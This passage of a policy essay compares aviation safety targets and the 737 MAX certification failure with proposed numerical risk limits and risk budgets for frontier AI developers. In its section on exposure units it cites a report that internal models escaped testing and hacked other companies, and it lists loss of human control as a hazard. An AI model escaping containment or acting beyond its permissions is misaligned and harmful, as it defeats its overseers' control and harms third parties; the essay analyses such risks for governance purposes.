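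Downer uses Concorde, where the numerical approach began, to show what happens without that inheritance. Concorde differed radically from other airliners and had one fatal crash in only about 50,000 flights. Its fatal accident rate per flight was about 30 times that of large Western-built jets in the 1990s. One crash is weak evidence, but an aircraft as safe as those jets would have had only about a 3% chance of any fatal crash in so few flights.

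Downer persuasively explains where confidence in the overall accident rate comes from, but it is less clear how similar two designs must be for the record of one to count as evidence for the other. He treats composites as a cautious step, but notes that Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered them a radical innovation. Designers also can't use the record of earlier aircraft to determine how often mechanics should inspect a new hydraulic valve.

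### The case for keeping the number

Engineers can accept much of this and still defend the 10^-9 limit, because to calculate a probability the maker has to list the combinations of failures that lead to a catastrophe. That exposes weak points even if the final figure is wrong. In the two-channel example, leaving a failure undetected for up to 1,000 hours made the condition a hundred times more likely. A designer can learn from that comparison without trusting either probability.

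A requirement can be meaningful even if nobody can verify that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini consider 10^-9 failures per hour a reasonable limit for one critical system, because a large fleet flies for decades and each aircraft has many such systems.

When the probability of a failure is too uncertain, the fail-safe rules require a design that survives it. British nuclear guidelines similarly treated a safety-critical program as failing at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so the rest of the protection had to come from separate safety systems. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* also calls for designs with few enough interacting parts to be analyzed accurately.

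*Beyond Normal Accidents* makes a related objection to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that adding safety features to complex systems makes accidents more likely. It says that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers. Removing a hazard altogether, for instance, adds no backup that someone must then show to be independent.

Engineers disagree more about software. Some want to stop asking for probabilities of design faults because they think doing so invites self-deception. Others think it was right to certify software through development assurance, without a probability. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They describe the second as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement.

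By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that good development practice was better evidence that a program has no dangerous faults than that it fails at some particular tiny rate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program is flawless and thinks that it would otherwise fail 10^-6 times per hour. The expected failure rate is then 1% of 10^-6, or 10^-8 per hour. To bring it down to 10^-9, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure, which may still be hard to justify. The result depends heavily on confidence in the development process, and they found little hard evidence of how well recommended practices work.

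### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX should have had both kinds of protection, because it was the fourth generation of an aircraft first certified in 1967 and Boeing assessed its systems using the FAA's guidance. But two 737 MAXs crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

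NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard, even at the full movement MCAS could command. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path. It also assumed that they would then correct the trim at once and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

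Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

A major condition may occur up to 10^-5 times per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have nine unintended MCAS activations a year and stay within the limit. That would be tolerable only if nearly every crew coped. The NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, the crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The other two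 flights crashed.

Better failure data for the sensor could not have corrected this mistake, because Boeing had misjudged the severity before anyone compared a probability with a limit. If Boeing had rated the condition catastrophic, the fail-safe principle would also have made relying on one sensor very hard to justify. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, a Boeing test pilot had encountered a ten-second MCAS scenario described as "catastrophic", which was a warning that the severity class depended on how fast pilots reacted.

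Investigators also found that the assessment had not kept up with changes to MCAS. Boeing first designed the system for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. Boeing repeated the simulator assessment in 2016 and kept the same class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". AVweb's *Review Panel* reports the review's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

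The review's findings are also a problem for Downer's argument. Rules for modified aircraft let a manufacturer skip examining the parts of an approved design that a change doesn't affect. The review found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how they interacted with the crew. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. A long service record therefore provides little evidence about new interactions between familiar parts.

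Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees them as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened. He says the same of the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because somebody had not bolted it properly. He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, because he can always blame a crash of a familiar design on the company instead of treating it as evidence against the theory.

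MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) reports that the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and in its delegation of certification work. The NTSB made seven recommendations after finding that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) says that, for the redesigned MCAS, Boeing wrote a new document explaining how its aircraft-level and system-level hazard assessments fitted together and how a bottom-up analysis verified them.

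In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require whole-aircraft safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. These measures improve the inputs to the calculation, but they don't make a probability of 10^-9 easier to verify.

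### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning raises the same difficulty. A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. A neural network could, for instance, find the runway in a camera image. Development assurance relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, but engineers cannot trace a given number inside a trained network to any single requirement.

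EASA proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a process standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA's counterpart to development assurance is "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions under which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained network on examples that were not used in training.

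Such tests can support modest claims. If a network handles 300,000 independent and representative images correctly, its error rate is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause a catastrophe, demonstrating a limit of 10^-9 per hour would require the network to handle about 10^14 test images correctly. Successive images are also nearly identical, so a long video contains far fewer independent tests than frames.

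The network's error rate does not need to be nearly as low if no single wrong answer is dangerous. Designers can achieve this by, for example, comparing each answer with satellite navigation and rejecting it if the two disagree. A second camera would be a poorer check, because the same fog or low sun could cause errors with both cameras.

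## Which risk limits have been proposed for AI

Researchers have proposed numerical limits on the risk from AI, and several cite aviation's 10^-9 as an example to follow. Most of these limits would apply to a single AI system or company, and the best-known proposals don't divide a total risk limit among companies.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer has to add safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might rule out releasing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage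 points.

The same capability can carry very different risks. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. But a developer can test what its model can do much more easily than it can estimate these other factors.

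In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then model the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the estimated risk becomes too high. The company would then rely mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model. Airspace planners similarly used a collision target to work out how accurately aircraft had to hold their height.

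Koessler and her co-authors do not think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to be the only basis for a decision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about malicious groups. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result.

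They argue that risk thresholds let a company express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard. Brooker would have recognised this advantage from aviation. If the company instead sets separate capability thresholds for each, it may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to help much in choosing one for AI. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report tolerable likelihoods from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year, a 100,000-fold range. They suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

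They also point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer hazards, since those hazards make up a smaller part of the overall risk. This is the reasoning behind apportionment, but their example combines limits instead of dividing them. The US space industry used to limit the risks from debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch to 30 × 10^-6 each. To simplify licensing, it switched to one combined limit of 10^-4. A launch with a debris risk of 80 × 10^-6 and a risk of 5 × 10^-6 from each of the other hazards would have failed under the old limits but passes under the new one, because its total risk is 90 × 10^-6. The combined limit gives the launch company more freedom, which makes sense when one company controls all three hazards.

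### Comparisons with other industries

Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which they wrote for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that they stay within that limit, and inspectors keep checking that they do. When Behrens and Özcan reviewed AI developers' policies in October 2024, the developers were setting their own thresholds and no outside body was enforcing them.

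The comparison supports having a public authority set the limits, but it gives less support for dividing a total risk limit into smaller ones. US nuclear operators must keep the risk of core damage below 10^-4 per reactor-year. This limit applies to each reactor, so the total risk grows with the number of reactors. A country with 50 reactors at the limit would have one such accident every 200 years on average, and a country with 100 would have one every 100 years. Regulators also set limits on pesticide residues in food and weigh a drug's benefits against its harms product by product.

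At the AI Action Summit, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK government's AI Security Institute discussed the comparison with representatives of aviation and nuclear power, AI developers, researchers and officials. The organisers' summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants warned that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose system has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

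That reply is a good answer to the claim that AI is too young for a limit, since an authority can decide what it will tolerate before anyone can measure the risk. It doesn't answer the objection about general-purpose systems. A reactor has one main purpose and a few outcomes its designers most need to prevent, while a language model can contribute to fraud, cyberattacks and many other harms.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations model risk. It finds that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies most heavily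 on deterministic requirements and does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

From this they argue that AI needs both kinds of requirement, and that the probability of some extremely severe harms "must be zero". The second claim goes beyond their evidence. An airliner that can climb with one engine out may still crash if another fails, and aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures leaves some risk from combinations of failures. The submarine programme promises "maximum reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. Their main example of a deterministic method in cybersecurity is a system for scoring the severity of software flaws, which doesn't guarantee that any attack will fail.

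The paper acknowledges that developers cannot currently give such guarantees for AI. Engineers can list the severe accidents that a reactor must withstand because they understand how its parts work. Developers train an AI model rather than designing its internal logic, so they cannot make a complete list, and the model may find ways around a rule. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems.

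It also outlines how regulators could use probability estimates in the meantime. For each system, developers would model the risks and independent experts would audit the results. When deciding whether to allow deployment, a regulator would compare the results with a tolerance that society had set in advance. The paper leaves the choice of tolerance to policymakers.

### A tolerance for society, set by each company

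The regulatory outline comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), an earlier proposal by several of the same people at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which corresponds to the overall safety target in aviation. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this tolerance through a democratic process, but because none had done so, they ask each developer to set and publish its own for now.

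Connecting these two ideas requires a way to turn society's tolerance for risk into a limit for each developer, which Campos and colleagues do not provide. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each adopted this limit for their own models, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack could reach 41% a year. To be sure the combined chance stayed within 10%, the five would need limits that add up to 10%, such as 2% each.

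They are more specific about how a developer would stay within its limit. The developer would choose measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and of whether its safeguards work. Experts would estimate, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. For a given risk tolerance, a higher score on those tasks would require stronger safeguards. If the developer could not provide them, it would have to pause development.

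Their account of aviation makes the FAA's standard look stricter than it is. The limit of one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft, applies to each catastrophic failure condition. They describe it as the limit for all catastrophic accidents, but the total for aircraft systems is a hundred times higher.

Koessler et al. and the OECD summary also quote 10^-9 without giving the overall target from which regulators derived it. A developer or regulator who copied the number would therefore be treating one hazard's share of a risk budget as the whole budget.

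### Who should set the limit

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the average answers for some of the statements.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
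| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly did not want companies to set their own limits, which Campos and his co-authors propose as a stopgap. The experts' opposition to a single risk threshold is weaker evidence of their views on a risk budget, which has a limit for each hazard as well as one for the total. The survey's question about the number of thresholds did not include that combination as an option.

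Respondents from companies also differed from the rest on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, as Koessler and her co-authors recommend. Their average response was −0.08, compared with 0.70 among other respondents. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The survey's organisers caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They invited experts from the OECD's network and other AI researchers, but fewer than half took part, so the averages reflect an interested group rather than the whole field.

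### Risk budgets for AI

*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a web page about AI safety, applies risk budgeting to AI more directly than the other proposals. It combines fault trees from engineering, a formula from finance for dividing a portfolio's risk, and payment schemes from economics that reward honest reporting.

The finance formula, called Euler allocation, calculates how much each part of a portfolio contributes to its total risk:

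contribution of part i = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the size of the part, and ∂R/∂xᵢ is how fast the total risk R rises as that part grows. Suppose two investments have sizes of 3 and 4, and their combined risk is √(3² + 4²), or 5. The formula assigns 1.8 to the first and 3.2 to the second, which add up to 5. This works only if doubling every part doubles the total risk. According to the page, somebody would first have to develop a measure of AI risk with that property, and the financial approach had notable failures in 2008.

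The organisation closest to a risk knows most about it and may gain from misreporting it. The payment schemes address this problem, which aviation authorities also face. The page suggests, for example, making development teams financially responsible for safety failures. It also recommends large safety margins, like those in pharmacology, where a permitted dose may be 100 to 1,000 times lower than the evidence alone would suggest.

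*Quantified Risk Budgeting* is a weak source. It names no author or institution, and it recommends Wikipedia articles as further reading on two of its central topics. Any divided budget would depend on how the safety properties of components combine, but the page's planned section on this has not been written. The page also treats 10^-9 per flight hour as a target for a whole system, although the figure applies to a single failure condition. It does not propose a total risk budget for AI and is best read as a list of methods worth testing.

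*CENTRY* (2026), a research paper on estimating AI risk continuously, proposes a more formal budget, but only for a single AI system. It sets separate maximum risks for the system's datasets, hardware and models, and adds them to get the system's budget. It then updates its estimates to show how much of the budget each part is using. As in aviation, a system can stay within its overall budget while one part exceeds its own. The paper warns that the parts' risks may not add up exactly to the system's risk, so the budget has to leave room for the difference.

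This is more like a budget for one aircraft than one for an industry. It is also built from the bottom up, by adding the limits for the parts to get the total.

### Developers' frameworks in 2026

Several frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the developers test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. The frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how often developers test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold.

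Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared how three leading companies word their thresholds. OpenAI's second-highest threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but contains no number. Anthropic's policy had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one.

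The difference had practical effects two months later. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having reached its cyber threshold and added safeguards. The more capable Anthropic model triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold.

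Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all companies: a model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full simulated attack was distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid reacting to one lucky result. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky success would still trigger the requirement.

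They also estimate the risk behind the threshold by multiplying, for each kind of attack, the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then comparing the results with and without AI. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if anyone could use it. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure that California law uses for a single catastrophic incident. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

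These results are rough. They assume that cybercrime now costs $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers also relied on their own assumptions about how well restrictions work and left out defenders' use of AI. However, the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion even at the low end of the range for present cybercrime, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figure. For biological weapons, the researchers judged the evidence too limited to support any numerical standard.

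Legislators have not set an overall risk limit either. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but no limit on probability. SB-53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework has less to comply with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds based on measured risk or actual harm as promising but hard to apply, partly because a developer may not know what happens after it releases a downloadable model.

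### How limits for single companies add up

The proposals differ in what they limit and who would set the number.

| Proposal | Whose risk | Unit | Who sets it | Is a total divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | One company's system | Likelihood and severity of harm | Companies now, ideally regulators | No |
| Campos and colleagues | Society's total in principle, one developer's in practice | Probability and severity per year | Developers now, regulators later | No |
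| Touzet and colleagues | One system | Probability and severity of harm | Policymakers | No |
| Anterola and colleagues | One model and its form of release | Expected harm per year; test results | A common minimum for all companies | No |
| *CENTRY* | One system | Estimated risk of each part | Left open | Limits for parts are added up |
| *Quantified Risk Budgeting* | AI systems and their components | Left open | Left open | Yes, but without figures |

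Developers know that their separate limits don't control the overall risk. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations adopt similar protections. But a framework can also allow a developer to accept more risk because of what its competitors do. In its framework, OpenAI considers marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing risk, and that existing risk may include other companies' models.

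Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can rise unnoticed if each company measures from a baseline that keeps moving. Suppose each release may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. If five companies each release two models a year and use the whole allowance every time, that chance rises by one percentage point a year. After five years it is five points higher, even though every release met the limit.

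A fixed baseline doesn't limit the combined risk from several models. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the company can't justify a new model by comparing it with its last one. But the comparison covers one model at a time, and ten models could each stay just below the threshold. European transport regulators use a stricter principle, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The JAA applied similar reasoning when it held new aircraft to the accident rate of existing ones. For AI, Ziosi and her co-authors list the accumulation of risk across companies as an open problem and assign it jointly to developers, researchers, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations.

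## Whether an AI risk budget could be divided in the aviation way

To divide an AI risk budget as aviation authorities do, a society would set one limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe and give each developer a share of it for each hazard. The case for doing this rests on seven premises:

1. Society can agree on a total.
2. Some existing rate of harm can anchor that total.
3. The risk has a meaningful exposure unit.
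4. The list of hazards and developers is close to complete.
5. Each risk belongs to one holder who can control it.
6. Developers can show that they stay within their shares.
7. Some authority holds the total and can refuse approval.

The summation rule is a theorem, so it holds for AI as well as for aircraft. But if the list of hazards has gaps or nobody can check compliance, every developer could appear to comply while the actual risk exceeded the total budget.

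### An invented budget

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society defines an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI causes more than a million deaths, and decides to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) chance of one per year. It reserves half of this for causes nobody has listed and for causes that involve several developers at once. It splits the other half equally among ten developers, and then splits each developer's share equally among five hazards: biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, accidents in automated systems, military escalation, and loss of human control over a model.

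| Part of the budget | Number of shares | Size of each, per year | Sum, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 1 | 5 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| Ten developers, five hazards each | 50 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| Total | | | 10^-4 |

Each developer may contribute a risk of 5 × 10^-6 a year across its five hazards. If all developers comply and the reserve is large enough, the chance of a catastrophe is at most about 0.1% in a decade.

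Suppose there is no common total, and each of the ten developers decides that a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe from its own models is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Correlation between the risks cannot raise it above 10%, the sum of the ten limits. If all ten companies' models always failed together, the chance would fall to 1%, which is still a hundred times the invented total. If the risks are independent and stay the same for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

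Doubling the number of developers causes trouble for both approaches.

| Developers | Each accepts, per year | Combined, if independent | Combined, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the last row, twenty developers with the original shares use up the total of 10^-4 and leave nothing for the reserve. To restore the reserve, the authority would have to halve every share to 5 × 10^-7, so the original ten would face stricter limits only because competitors had entered the market. The authority could avoid this by holding some shares back for newcomers.

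Giving every company equal shares would also reward developers for splitting into several companies. A developer that formed two subsidiaries would get two sets of shares, much as an aircraft maker that lists a failure condition twice gets two allowances. The authority could instead base shares on how much people use each developer's models, but that would favour the largest companies.

### Agreeing on a total

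People who have thought carefully about how much catastrophe risk is tolerable have reached very different answers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considered physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. He concluded that a policy consistent with government limits on radiation would allow a risk of no more than about 10^-15 per year, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

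Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, led to cures for ageing. In his simplest model, launching it raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would fall to 33%.

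Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations, which many people most want to protect, for separate analysis. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Better data would not settle this dispute, because it is partly about whose lives count and how much benefit can justify a risk to everyone.

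Supporters of a budget can reply that aviation's totals did not come from a consensus either. Regulators chose the figures as a matter of policy, rounded them and kept them. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that decides to release a model necessarily accepts some risk. If nobody sets a total, the combined risk still exists at a level nobody chose.

Limits used in other fields offer some guidance on the total. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6, according to Koessler and colleagues. If the catastrophe in the invented budget killed everyone, each person would face a yearly risk of 10^-4, which is right at the British threshold for unacceptable risk. Among eight billion people, that would be 800,000 expected deaths a year. A total of 10^-4 therefore looks lenient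 for human extinction, though it might be reasonable for a much smaller disaster.

A society could also compare costs and benefits. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from US policymakers' value of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. By the same reasoning, avoiding a risk of 10^-4 is worth $1,000 per person each year. Legislators could compare that sum with what people would lose if AI developed more slowly.

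Polls show that the public favours caution, but not how much risk people would accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone with that concern might accept a risk of 10^-4, 10^-6 or none.

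Kent gives a good reason to choose a total anyway, before anyone estimates the risk. When physicists assessed a new particle collider in the United States, one team first wrote that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it. He wanted society to agree on limits in advance, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. A legislature could set such a limit for AI by vote, but it would be a political ceiling, which some people would consider far too high and others far too low.

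### Anchoring the total

Aviation regulators could start from an accident record, so people could agree on the present accident rate even while they argued about the right target. AI has caused no catastrophe of the kind in the hypothetical budget, so people have only personal estimates of the present risk.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes this as a personal estimate and adds that he judges current models low-risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers' figures for an AI catastrophe include 10%, 20% and sometimes much more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives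 a wider range, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

A 10% chance in a decade averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the invented total. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure should therefore conclude that developers have to cut the risk at least a hundredfold, while anyone who agrees with LeCun should conclude that they already comply. Applied to AI, the JAA's rule that new aircraft be no worse than existing ones would also give a perverse result, because anyone who thinks the present risk is 1% a year would set the limit at 1% a year.

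The survey found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to study it. A regulator can't determine from this finding whose estimate to use.

Supporters of an AI risk budget do not need a historical baseline, because the total expresses how much risk society will tolerate. Kent, for example, took his limit from radiation policy, so he did not need a record of planetary disasters.

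This reply works, but it gives up the valuable check of comparing assumptions with an accident record. The record for large jets was long enough to rule out some assumptions about how often their systems failed. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would give a regulator very little evidence about the yearly risk, because the chance of ten such years is 99.9% if the yearly risk is 0.01% and still 90% if it is 1%.

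### Choosing an exposure unit

Some harms from AI happen often enough for analysts to estimate their rates, such as the number of frauds or cyberattacks per year, per million tasks or per hour that AI agents run. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how models from both companies escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. If developers report every escape and how long they ran their models, a regulator can estimate the escape rate and see whether it is falling.

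A catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, so nobody could confirm a figure of 10^-4 per year by counting events. The figure only describes how strongly somebody expects the catastrophe. A yearly rate may also be the wrong measure if most of the risk comes from a single decision.

Bostrom cites earlier work that separates "state" risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, from "transition" risk, which people take once. He compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk every day, but the operation carries a much larger risk all at once. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Averaged over 500 years, that is 10^-4 per year, which would fit the invented budget. The FAA does not let aircraft makers average the risk of a landing failure over hours of cruise in this way.

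The authority could count the risk per decision instead. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could come largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If a developer makes four such decisions a year, a yearly share of 10^-6 becomes 2.5 × 10^-7 for each. The authority would need to define "decision" firmly, or a developer could present several releases as one.

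Converting between units can also mislead experts. Another team of physicists calculated that the collider had less than a 2 × 10^-8 chance of destroying the Earth in a ten-year run, and said that it was therefore safe to operate for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so at the upper bound, Kent's objection implies one expected catastrophe, or about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

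A budget that covers only AI risk would also count the benefit of delay but not the harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes both effects for AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Waiting leaves more time to find and reduce the risk of the launch, but it exposes society to other dangers for longer. Bostrom puts this harm at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. Supporters of the budget can answer that a legislature should weigh these deaths when it chooses the total. A limit on aviation accidents can be reasonable for the same reason, even though it leaves out the benefits of flying.

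### Listing the hazards and developers

Aircraft makers can work through a list of functions, but Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this for advanced AI, partly because models gain new abilities unexpectedly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add that a capable system can fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

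Listing the developers is easier, at least at first. Training the most capable models takes a lot of computing power, and the EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An authority could require every company that trains a model above such a threshold to register for a share of the risk budget. The authority would still miss anyone who built a dangerous model with less computing power, stole one, or modified a model that its developer had released for download.

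The reserve in the invented budget is meant to cover these gaps. Lundberg wanted a reserve in aviation, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unknown risks, and *Quantified Risk Budgeting* calls for large margins. Supporters can fairly say that aviation's hazard lists were incomplete too, and that regulators corrected them after accidents.

But nobody knows how large the reserve should be. Half of the total is convenient for an example, but no evidence supports it. If unlisted causes actually have a probability of 10^-3 per year, the risk is at least ten times the total even if every developer eliminates all five listed hazards. Aviation had decades of service in which crashes could reveal most kinds of failure. For AI, a reserve makes it clearer that the budget omits some causes, but the authority can't tell whether the reserve is big enough.

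### Finding a holder for each risk

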